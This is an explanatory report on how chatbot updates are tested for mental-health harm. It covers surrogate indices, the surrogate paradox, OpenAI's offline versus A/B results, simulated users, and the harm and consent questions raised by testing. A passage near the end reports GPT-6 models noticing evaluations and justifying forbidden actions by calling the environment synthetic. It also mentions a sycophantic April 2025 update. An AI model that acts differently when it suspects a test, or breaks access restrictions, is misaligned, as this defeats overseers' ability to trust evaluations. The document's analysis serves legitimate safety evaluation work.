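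According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They kept the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed and randomly assigned each to that drug or a placebo, so everyone in the main comparison had already responded well on the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

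*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other examples from medicine. Hormone replacement therapy improved blood lipids but led to more heart attacks, and fluoride treatment made bones denser while fractures increased.

A correlation between surrogate and outcome can mislead in this way for two main reasons:

- They may share a cause. A badly damaged heart could produce both extra beats and sudden death, and a drug that removes the beats would leave the damage.
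- The treatment may affect the outcome by another route. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug with a risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk grows in step with the drug's benefit, patients whose surrogate improves may live no longer.

A chatbot's user ratings can be a poor stand-in for how users fare later. Contented people may give higher ratings and also do better later, even if raising ratings does nothing to improve people's lives. An update that flatters users would then raise ratings but leave their lives no better, and it could harm some of them by confirming a delusion.

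### The surrogate index

If a single early measure misses part of an update's effect, a company can combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for this that technology companies have widely adopted:

1. Find a set of people whose early measures and late outcome are both on record. These can be past users, and nobody needs to have randomly assigned them to anything.
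2. Fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures $S$ and from characteristics $X$ recorded beforehand, such as age. The prediction, $\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$, is the surrogate index.
3. Run the new experiment just long enough to collect the early measures, and calculate the index for everyone in it.
4. Subtract the mean index in the old arm from the mean index in the new arm. This is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

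Suppose that in past data, each additional active day in the first two weeks is associated with 0.8 more points of satisfaction six months later, on a 100-point scale, and each additional star in a user's average rating with 3 more points. If an update adds 0.2 active days and 0.05 stars, its estimated long-term effect on satisfaction is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.31$ points.

The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions:

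- Unconfoundedness: the arms are alike before the experiment, apart from recorded differences. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, so the update has no effect on the outcome that bypasses them.
- Comparability: people with the same early measures and characteristics have the same average outcome in the past data and in the experiment.

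Athey and colleagues used advertising to explain why one measure is seldom enough. If most past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks will overestimate its sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. A sycophantic chatbot update is similar because it raises ratings without the improvement that higher ratings used to indicate.

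#### A job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results and tried to estimate them from its early results, using an index they had fitted on 13,725 people in three other parts of the state.

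| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points (0.7) |

After six quarters, anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 5 points. The index was off by only 0.3 points, and its standard error was half that of the nine-year result.

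With one quarter of data, however, the index was precise but wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4. The standard error covers chance variation but not the error from a missing surrogate. An analyst with only the first quarter's results could not have detected this error, because the surrogacy assumption can't be tested until the late outcome has been measured in the experiment itself.

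Since Athey and colleagues had that outcome, they could test their assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held up well, but comparability failed. Among people with the same early records, those in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 points lower than those elsewhere. The estimate was still good, possibly because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels when the analyst subtracts one arm from the other.

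Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from minus 18.6 to plus 12.4 points, so they don't show whether the programme helped. The same reasoning applies to a rare crisis. Suppose two equally large arms look identical on every early measure, and 0.15% of all their users will later have a crisis. Unless the company assumes surrogacy, it can't rule out that all of those users are in the old arm, or that all of them are in the new one.

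The example is also an easy one, because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six used as surrogates. If two weeks of chatbot use served as a surrogate for hospital admission six months later, the outcome would not include the surrogate.

### How surrogates have performed at technology companies

Netflix published the largest test of the method. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 past tests of personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 new versions. For each version, they used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its daily average over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

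The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether the effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. Most versions had no significant effect by either method, which made high agreement easier to reach. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days and none were significantly worse. The index identified 65% of all the versions that had a significant benefit after 63 days.

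Zhang and colleagues argued that Netflix could make up for the missed successes by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of nine. Running more tests can't make up for a missed harm, because finding more good updates doesn't help the people hurt by a bad one. The comparison also used averages over all members, and the long-term outcome included the early days, as in the job-training example. It shows that early engagement predicts later engagement well, but it doesn't show that early engagement predicts anyone's health.

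#### Learning from past experiments

Google's researchers chose early measures by asking which ones had moved together with the long-term metric in earlier tests. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They defined the quality of a proxy, their term for a short-term stand-in, as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

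$$\text{quality} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

- $r$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric across experiments.
- Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy. It shrinks as the number of users grows.
- Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose a count of harmful replies has an $r$ of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 4, while thumbs ratings have an $r$ of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25. The count scores 0.40 and the ratings score 0.45, so the company would choose the ratings. With ten times as many users, the count scores 0.76 and the ratings score 0.49, so it would choose the count. A company that runs small tests and follows this rule will tend to pick sensitive metrics over those that track harm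 most closely.

Google's best combination of proxies had a quality of 0.30. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, as the paper assumes, a proxy of that quality predicts the direction of the long-term effect correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the errors would be on changes with almost no effect, where the direction hardly matters.

Netflix has used past experiments in a similar way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers compared a new proxy with the old one on 123 past tests, which they had deliberately picked to resemble future tests. Netflix then adopted the new proxy and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

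#### What practitioners reported in 2026

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. The experts also described how a surrogate can stop predicting the later outcome when teams try to raise it directly. For example, people who are active on day 7 may tend to be active on day 60, but a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone more likely to stay.

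Most participants thought that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones, except when the quality of content changes. Those changes seem most similar to changes in how a chatbot answers. When YouTube lowered the ranking of trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen after three months. When Facebook switched off some of its measures against clickbait for a random group, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

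Sigerson and colleagues noted that chatbots may pose a similar problem, with changes to the model in place of changes to a ranking algorithm. They also found two problems that would make harm especially hard to predict. Platforms usually end obviously bad tests early, so they have few long-term records of harmful changes to learn from. And to learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many.

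The alternative is to learn from ordinary usage data, as in the first step of the surrogate index. But a hidden cause, such as having more free time, may lead people to use a service more both now and later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such causes lead an index to overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for them.

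### The surrogate paradox

CAST is an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

For a chatbot, the paradox can occur even if longer use really is good for most people. Suppose that for 99.85% of users, each additional hour of use per week raises satisfaction six months later by 1 point on a 100-point scale. For the other 0.15%, who are vulnerable, each additional hour lowers it by 10 points. If both groups have the same average use and the same spread, a straight line fitted to all users has a slope of

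$$0.9985 \times 1 + 0.0015 \times (-10) \approx 0.98$$

The company concludes that an hour adds 0.98 points for everyone. That estimate has the wrong sign for the vulnerable group, and more data would not correct it. The overall slope would turn negative only if vulnerable users lost more than 665 points per hour, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

Two updates show what follows:

| | Update A | Update B |
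|---|---|---|
| Additional weekly use, vulnerable users | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Additional weekly use, everyone else | 0.5 hours | none |
| Index, vulnerable users | +0.49 points | +1.97 points |
| True effect, vulnerable users | −5 points | −20 points |
| Index, all users | +0.49 points | +0.003 points |
| True effect, all users | +0.49 points | −0.03 points |

With update A, the index gives exactly the right average. If the company checked the index with a six-month experiment, as Netflix did over 63 days, the index would pass and the company would trust it more, even though the vulnerable users would lose 5 points each. Update B produces the surrogate paradox in the average as well. Use rises, and more use is associated with greater satisfaction, but average satisfaction falls. The fall is so small that no realistic experiment on all users would detect it.

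A company that could label the vulnerable users could fit a separate line relating their scores to their weekly use. If their weekly use varied by about 5 hours and their scores varied by 20 points for reasons other than use, 50 labelled users would be enough to estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.6 points per weekly hour. The slope might still not measure the chatbot's effect on them, because people who are getting worse may turn to it more, which would produce a negative slope even if the conversations did no harm.

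#### Attempts to measure the risk

Several recent papers estimate how likely the surrogate paradox is before anyone relies on a surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers a finished study that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome, followed by a new one that records only the surrogate. It estimates how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome could change from one study to the next before a benefit on the surrogate might hide harm to the outcome. According to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), earlier methods of this kind depend on strong assumptions, such as linear relationships and bell-shaped distributions.

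Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, took a more cautious approach. They scored a surrogate by how much it improves predictions of the treatment's effect on each individual:

$$\text{usefulness} = E\left[\Delta_Y^2\right] - E\left[(\Delta_Y - \Delta_g)^2\right]$$

Here $\Delta_Y$ is the treatment's effect on a person's outcome, and $\Delta_g$ is its effect on a rescaled version of the surrogate. Ignoring the surrogate gives a score of zero, so a negative score means that using it is worse than ignoring it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so Liu and colleagues considered a range of ways the two arms' results could be related and chose the rescaling with the best worst-case score. If the data can't rule out that the surrogate gets the direction of the effect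 wrong, the method shrinks the rescaled version towards zero.

This would discourage a company from relying on a dubious surrogate, but it wouldn't protect a very small group. The guarantee is that an update's effects on the rescaled surrogate and on the outcome agree on average across people. Update A easily satisfies that condition, because the two effects agree for 99.85% of users.

A treatment can harm some people even when it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes such a case, in which the treatment causes harm through a route other than the surrogate. For example, an update might strengthen a few users' delusions without lowering anyone's rating of the chatbot.

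One practical response is to look for groups in which a surrogate fails. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and flags these groups. Like any search through segments, it depends on what the company has recorded about its users.

### Candidate surrogates for chatbot harm

A chatbot company could try several early measures as warnings of later harm. A measure is useful only if it changes when an update changes a clinical outcome, such as admission to a psychiatric hospital, or a social one, such as loneliness.

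The number of undesired responses is the most direct candidate for an early measure. A reply that encourages suicide is bad whatever happens next, so a company has good reason to count such replies even if the count doesn't predict later outcomes. The link between these replies and later events, though, rests on clinicians' judgement. OpenAI's clinicians graded the text of replies, Transluce used simulated users, and Sharma and colleagues did not follow people from one conversation to the next. None of this work provides evidence of how many crises follow a thousand undesired responses.

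A test needs far fewer users to detect a rise in harmful replies than a rise in suicides, because harmful replies are much more common. But a rise in harmful replies doesn't necessarily raise the suicide rate by the same proportion. If harmful replies contributed to 5% of suicides among users, a one-third increase in harmful replies would raise the suicide rate by less than 2%.

The evidence on emotional reliance is mixed. In the trial by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, friendlier versions of a chatbot increased attachment without a detectable change in average emotional health. An index that treated attachment as a sign of worsening health would have predicted a decline that the trial did not find. The trial also did not show that attachment leads to any clinical condition. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is only a correlation.

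Very long sessions are easy to count but hard to interpret. A person may talk to a chatbot for six hours because of a delusion or a programming project, and an update that makes the model better at programming could also lengthen sessions. In the most relevant experiment, Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI for two weeks, after which participants were slightly less lonely. This is evidence about a social outcome, but the experiment removed AI altogether instead of shortening sessions. None of the four trials randomly varied session length, so they provide no evidence on whether long sessions cause clinical harm or how long is too long.

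Sleep loss has the clearest medical basis as an early measure, since a reduced need for sleep is a symptom of mania and losing sleep can help to trigger an episode. But a chatbot company can see only when people send messages, not when they sleep. Messages at four in the morning may come from someone becoming manic, or from a night nurse, a traveller or the parent of a new baby. The chatbot trials were too small to show whether an update that changes night-time use also changes the risk of mania.

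#### How a company could test them

To check any of these measures against Prentice's criterion, a company would need an experiment that recorded each user's arm, early measure and late outcome. For a rare outcome, that takes roughly as many users and as much time as measuring the outcome directly. The early measure can reduce the users and time needed only for later updates, and only if its relationship to the late outcome still holds. A new model might give fewer undesired responses but make each one more persuasive, and then estimates of crises based on the old relationship would be too low.

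Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* warns of the same problem with a metric that estimates revenue by multiplying the number of each type of user action by that action's past average value. The estimate is wrong when a product change alters what an action is worth.

For goals that are hard to measure, Microsoft recommends trying a metric on past A/B tests that staff can confidently label good or bad. OpenAI has at least one clear example of a bad update, the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If it kept suitable records of that test, it could check which candidate measures would have distinguished the update from the previous model. A measure that failed this check would be a poor guardrail against sycophancy. Passing would show that a measure can detect a model already known to be bad, but its link to crises, hospital admissions or deaths would remain untested.

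## What tests of chatbot updates have shown before full release

Of the early measures a chatbot company could use, OpenAI has reported one from A/B tests of its own models, the count of undesired responses. It publishes the results in system cards, beside the same models' scores in offline evaluations. The A/B tests and offline evaluations have given conflicting results several times, most recently about self-harm.

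### OpenAI's system cards in order

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first scores from the offline tests that the company added in October 2025. One set of difficult conversations covers emotional reliance, and the other covers delusions, psychosis and mania, which OpenAI labels "mental health". The default ChatGPT model of August 2025 gave an acceptable reply in 27% of the mental health conversations, and the version that replaced it in October did so in 93%. Neither set existed when OpenAI launched the August model, so the company learned of that model's low score only afterwards.

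About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added measurements from A/B tests. OpenAI described them as an early signal with "wide error bars", because undesired responses in sensitive situations are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) also mention online results. The offline results below compare each model with the one before it.

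| Model | Subject | Offline result | Online result | Stated confidence in online result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Low |
| | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse | Low |
| | Self-harm | Not listed as worse | Neutral | Low |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | Mental health | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better | High |
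| | Self-harm | Not listed as worse | Better | Low |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | Worse | No increase observed | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Self-harm and mental health | Largely comparable | No increase observed | Not stated |
| | Emotional reliance | Worse, but not significantly | No increase observed | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | Significantly worse with simulated users | No increase observed | Not stated |
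| | Mental health and emotional reliance | Largely comparable | No increase observed | Not stated |

GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests using prepared conversations about emotional reliance, but better in an online test with live users. This was the only online result with high confidence. A small sample can't easily explain the disagreement, since the online test was evidently large enough to show a difference.

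For GPT-5.1 Instant, both tests suggested more problems with emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it still did better than the August model and promising to investigate further. OpenAI also began reporting online results in less detail. In November 2025 it gave the direction of change and a level of confidence for each subject, but in 2026 it gave only one sentence per system card.

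The offline self-harm scores show how comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide a larger change. In the May card, GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.4% of the difficult self-harm conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 11.6% and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 12.2%. OpenAI correctly described the increase from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 as not significant, but the failure rate had nearly doubled since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant had failed 16.4%, so performance did not worsen with every update.

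In March, OpenAI promised to keep monitoring GPT-5.3 Instant and to investigate why the offline and online results differed. The May and August cards repeat this promise almost word for word and give no findings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, includes tests with simulated users and separate tests for users under 18. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, highlights the under-18 score for emotional reliance, which fell from 0.927 for the previous Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users. The failure rate on these deliberately difficult cases therefore rose from about 7% to 27%.

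An A/B test could easily check for a change of that size. If undesired responses to teenagers rose in the same proportion in ordinary use, about five cases with the old model and 19 with the new one would be statistically significant. OpenAI already estimates which users are under 18 to apply stricter safeguards, so it could compare the two models within that group.

OpenAI continued the simulated-user tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6.1 Terra later in October.

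None of the public evidence about other developers' models shows how an update changed the replies that live users got in a randomised test. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations measured how often certain problems occurred in one week, but did not compare randomly assigned groups. Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to Claude about mental health, and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare its consumer chatbot with the version sold to developers. Transluce tested Meta's models too, but none from companies that specialise in companion apps, whose users may be especially attached to the product.

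### Whether "no increase observed" means no increase

In each of its 2026 cards in the table, OpenAI wrote that it "did not observe an increase" in undesired responses. To conclude that there was none, we would also have to assume that:

- the test was large enough to show any increase that matters
- OpenAI's method of finding undesired responses was equally accurate for both models
- the tested model and users were the same as those at launch
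- any harm took the form of undesired responses and appeared during the test

OpenAI didn't report in the cards how many users were in the tests, or what it counted as observing an increase. It may have meant that the new arm had no more undesired responses than the old one, or that it had more but the difference was not significant. Suppose an update raises the number of people who get a harmful reply by a third, as in the invented example. With 100,000 users per arm, the new arm would have no more cases than the old one about 24% of the time, and the difference would not be significant about 88% of the time. With a million users per arm, the first figure falls to less than 1% and the second to 28%.

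The same calculation applies to the March update, where the failure rate for self-harm rose by 81% in offline tests. If undesired responses in ordinary use had risen by the same percentage, an A/B test would have needed about 33 cases in the arm using the old model to have 80% power, or about 250,000 users per arm at the rates in the invented example. If OpenAI's test was that large, its online result is fairly strong evidence against such an increase. A test with 100,000 users per arm would miss an increase of that size more than half the time.

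Several reassuring results in a row are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If three successive updates each raised the rate by a third, the final rate would be 2.4 times the original, but testing each update with 100,000 users per arm would miss all three increases about 60% of the time.

A grader that misses more of the new model's bad replies than the old model's can hide an increase, however large the sample. The cards give no error rates for the online measurements. A result for one version of a model also may not hold for the next. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026, a month after publishing its card, and used the June version as the baseline in August. Counting undesired responses would also miss slower effects, such as a gradual loss of contact with friends.

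OpenAI could support its conclusion by publishing a few more figures:

- the number of users assigned to each arm and the length of the test
- the number of people in each arm who got at least one undesired response
- a 95% confidence interval for the difference
- the non-inferiority margin, chosen before the test
- the shares of missed cases and false alarms in each arm, based on checks by people who didn't know which model had written the reply

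Suppose a company reported that 135 out of a million users got an undesired response with the old model and 130 with the new one. The 95% interval for the difference would run from 37 fewer to 27 more people per million. The update would pass a test that allowed an increase of up to 45 per million. Yet an increase of 27 per million, the upper limit of the interval, would still mean about 32,000 more people every two weeks among 1.2 billion users.

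If a company tested an update with 100,000 users in each arm and found 13 cases in each, it could write that it had observed no increase, but the confidence interval would include an increase of up to about 100 people per million.

### Why offline and online results disagree

The two tests cover different conversations. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, the offline test uses conversations that are close to a worst case, typically very long ones that contain undesired replies from earlier models. The offline test therefore measures what a new model does after a conversation has already gone wrong. Someone who starts a new conversation with the model may never reach that point, although someone who resumes an old one might.

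Let $h$ be the share of sensitive conversations that are as difficult as the offline ones. The failure rate in ordinary use is then

$$\text{live failure rate} = h \times f_{\text{hard}} + (1-h) \times f_{\text{other}}$$

where $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $f_{\text{other}}$ are the failure rates in difficult and other sensitive conversations. Suppose 1% of sensitive conversations are difficult, and an update raises the failure rate in these from 6.4% to 11.6%. In the other 99%, it lowers the rate from 1% to 0.9%. The overall rate falls from 1.05% to 1.01%, so the offline test correctly shows a decline in quality and the online test correctly shows an improvement.

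The average hides harm within the vulnerable group too, because milder cases outnumber the people in the longest and most troubled conversations, who are worse off. A company that found such a disagreement could check it by counting undesired responses separately in long conversations, though it would need a much larger test.

Safeguards outside the model could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI runs its standard offline tests without them, while live users may see a crisis hotline banner or have their conversation sent to a safer model. But safeguards may explain less than one would expect, because Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer chatbots than in the versions sold to developers.

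The graders may also differ between offline tests and live traffic. Offline, the grader knows that every conversation is about a sensitive subject. In live traffic, software has to find the few relevant conversations among millions before anyone can judge the replies, and it may miss people who hint at suicide without mentioning it.

Even on prepared conversations, automated graders make many mistakes. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, compared an automated judge with the majority view of human experts. The two agreed in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four language models with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The models systematically gave higher scores than the experts.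 Their ratings were reliable for how informative a reply was, but less reliable for safety.

Automated graders would distort a comparison between models if one model wrote more of the replies they overrate, such as well-organised answers that miss a warning sign.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models were increasingly aware of being evaluated. In tests of whether they would respect access restrictions, they often justified forbidden actions by saying the environment was synthetic. These tests didn't cover mental health, so they don't show whether such awareness would make a model more or less careful with a simulated person in crisis. But they weaken the assumption that a model treats simulated and real users alike.

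Chance could explain a single disagreement. If OpenAI tests a model on three subjects at the 5% level and nothing has changed, at least one result will be significant about 14% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement on self-harm, where the offline results got worse in both March and August.

When an offline test shows an increase in a severe harm and an online test does not, the online result should outweigh the offline one only if the online test could have detected a comparable change among the same kinds of users. Otherwise, the offline result is a good reason to read more conversations before release.

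### Tests with simulated users

Since GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI has tested its models in conversations with simulated users, which are language models playing people with particular histories and problems. It uses them because prepared conversations can't adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI grades every reply, not just the last one, and reports the share that complies with its policy.

Tests with simulated users need few conversations because every simulated user can be vulnerable. To detect a rise in harmful conversations from 9% to 12%, a company needs about 1,640 simulated conversations with each model. The A/B test in the invented example needs 1.09 million users per arm to include as many vulnerable people.

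Giving both models the same cases can reduce the number further. In the May card, OpenAI compared models on prepared conversations with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one model passes and the other fails. If the update made no difference, the old model should fail about half of those cases and the new model the other half.

Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reported that campaigners gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52. How strongly this suggests a real difference between the models depends on how many prompts each model alone failed, which can't be worked out from these totals. If GPT-5 failed on 11 prompts that GPT-4o handled safely, and the models' results matched on all the others, the p-value would be about 0.001. If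 GPT-5 alone failed on 30 prompts and GPT-4o alone failed on 19, it would be about 0.15.

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation was much larger and exposed no live users to risk. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours it measured. About half of these have well-understood effects on people in a crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and directed people to human support more often than older models did.

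The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task. Some models helped with a story even when its details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide. In a few cases, a model helped write farewell notes. Users might rate such help highly, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

Transluce's 50,000 conversations average about 650 for each of the 77 model variants. If the conversations were independent, comparing two variants could reliably detect a rise from 9% to about 14%. But they came from only 157 simulated users, and repeating a conversation with the same profile doesn't test the variant on a new kind of user.

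A smaller evaluation, described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six conversational intents to make 30 profiles. It included 810 conversations with nine chatbots, or 90 per chatbot. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated psychosis and mania and least common with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the conversations had at most ten turns, so the evaluation could not capture a delusion that builds up over weeks.

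The main uncertainty is whether simulated people behave like real ones. A language model may play many patients in much the same way, while real people with the same diagnosis differ widely in how they talk. Jared Moore, a researcher who had tested chatbots on invented messages from people in distress, told Tech Policy Press that he came to think simulations were not enough. He then studied real people's chat logs to see whether the person or the chatbot was driving the delusions in them.

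Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using data about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and published a privacy-preserving dataset describing them. A developer could use such data to weight each simulated profile by how common it is, which would bring the average closer to ordinary use. The weights would be least reliable for the rarest profiles, which may include those of the people at greatest risk. Weighting also cannot show what happens to a person after the conversation, because the users are simulated.

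### The price of detection

An A/B test can detect a harm only after some users have suffered it. The formula for rare events gives the expected number. If an update raises the rate of an event by a fraction $r$, a test with equal arms and 80% power will cause about this many additional events:

$$\text{additional events} \approx \frac{7.85\,(2+r)}{r}$$

The number of additional people harmed before an experiment can detect a given percentage rise in harm is the same however rare the harm is. For a rise of one third, about 55 additional people would receive a harmful reply before detection, or 49 if the company has perfect labels for vulnerable users. For a 10% rise in suicides, there would be about 165 additional deaths.

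A company that wants to be sure of finding small increases in harm must be prepared to cause more harmful events during the test. A test that can detect a doubling causes about 24 additional events, compared with 165 for one that can detect a 10% rise.

Changes to a test's design can reduce the number of people an update harms during the test. If the company gives the update to a small random group and compares it with a much larger group on the old model, chance variation in the larger group almost disappears. The number of people harmed then falls from 55 to about 31 when the test measures harmful replies. When it measures suicides, the number falls from 165 to about 100, even if everyone else on ChatGPT serves as the comparison. In a test with equal groups, checking the results five times with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds lowers the average number harmed by about a fifth, because a harmful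 update will often fail before the last check.

Testing an update for harmful replies does little harm to users compared with a full launch, but testing it for suicides would require so many of ChatGPT's users that the test would offer little more protection than a launch. A company can't responsibly plan to wait for enough deaths to measure suicide risk, so it needs offline tests and counts of undesired responses despite their weaknesses.

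If a company skips the A/B test and the update is harmful, people will still be harmed after launch, and the company is less likely to notice without a comparison group.

### Consent and the rules on testing

People who join a clinical trial learn what the treatments are and agree to take part. Users in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one, and have at most accepted general terms of service. US federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, normally require ethical review and informed consent, and call for additional safeguards for children and adults with impaired decision-making. But they mainly cover research that the federal government funds or conducts, so a company's tests of its own product usually fall outside them.

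An experiment at Facebook made this gap widely known. For one week in 2012, the company changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the news feeds of almost 690,000 people, to see whether their own posts would change. The journal that published the results in 2014 later acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but expressed concern that people might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

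The rules on real-world testing in the European Union's AI Act would not normally cover an A/B test of a general-purpose chatbot. They apply to high-risk systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A company that tests such a system outside a regulatory sandbox needs a plan approved by the authorities and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. It must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk under these rules just because people in a crisis use it. If its maker sold it as a treatment for depression, European rules on medical devices would probably apply.

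Other parts of the AI Act apply whether or not a company is running a test. One bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an extreme case, but it includes no guidance on testing an ordinary update.

Requiring consent from every user would change who is in the test, and someone in an acute crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent. A test that excludes vulnerable users can't show whether the update harms them, even if excluding them seems safer. At launch, far more of them would then be exposed to the update than would have been in the test.

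One compromise is to include known vulnerable users only after offline tests and early results from other users look good. The company could tell all users that it runs experiments and let them opt out. It could also give an independent board the power to stop an experiment, as large clinical trials do.

Medical researchers usually consider a randomised trial acceptable only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If a new chatbot model does significantly worse than the old one in offline tests with prepared conversations about self-harm, the company has some reason to believe that the new model is worse. It then needs a plan to stop the online experiment quickly and a stronger justification for testing the model on people at risk, such as evidence that the prepared conversations are unlike real ones.

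### Staged rollout and monitoring after launch

A staged rollout can work as a large A/B test if the company chooses at random who gets the update first. Suppose it gives the invented update to 1% of ChatGPT's users, or 12 million people. If harmful replies occur at a steady rate, the update would affect about 39 additional people on the first day. Comparing this group with the other 99% of users for one day would be enough to detect the harm with 80% power. A full launch would affect about 3,900 additional people a day.

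The company still has to grade the conversations, check the result and act on it before the next step. A rollout that finishes on its second day, as in April 2025, leaves little time for this. Developers with fewer users need longer steps. One with 20 million users would have to hold the rollout at 1% for about seven weeks, or at 10% for five to six days.

Comparing users who have the new model with those who don't is fair only if the company chooses at random who gets it at each stage. If it starts with employees, paying customers or one country, the people with the new model will differ from everyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying and free users different versions of GPT-5.6, so a simple comparison of the two groups after launch would mix the effect of the model with differences between the users.

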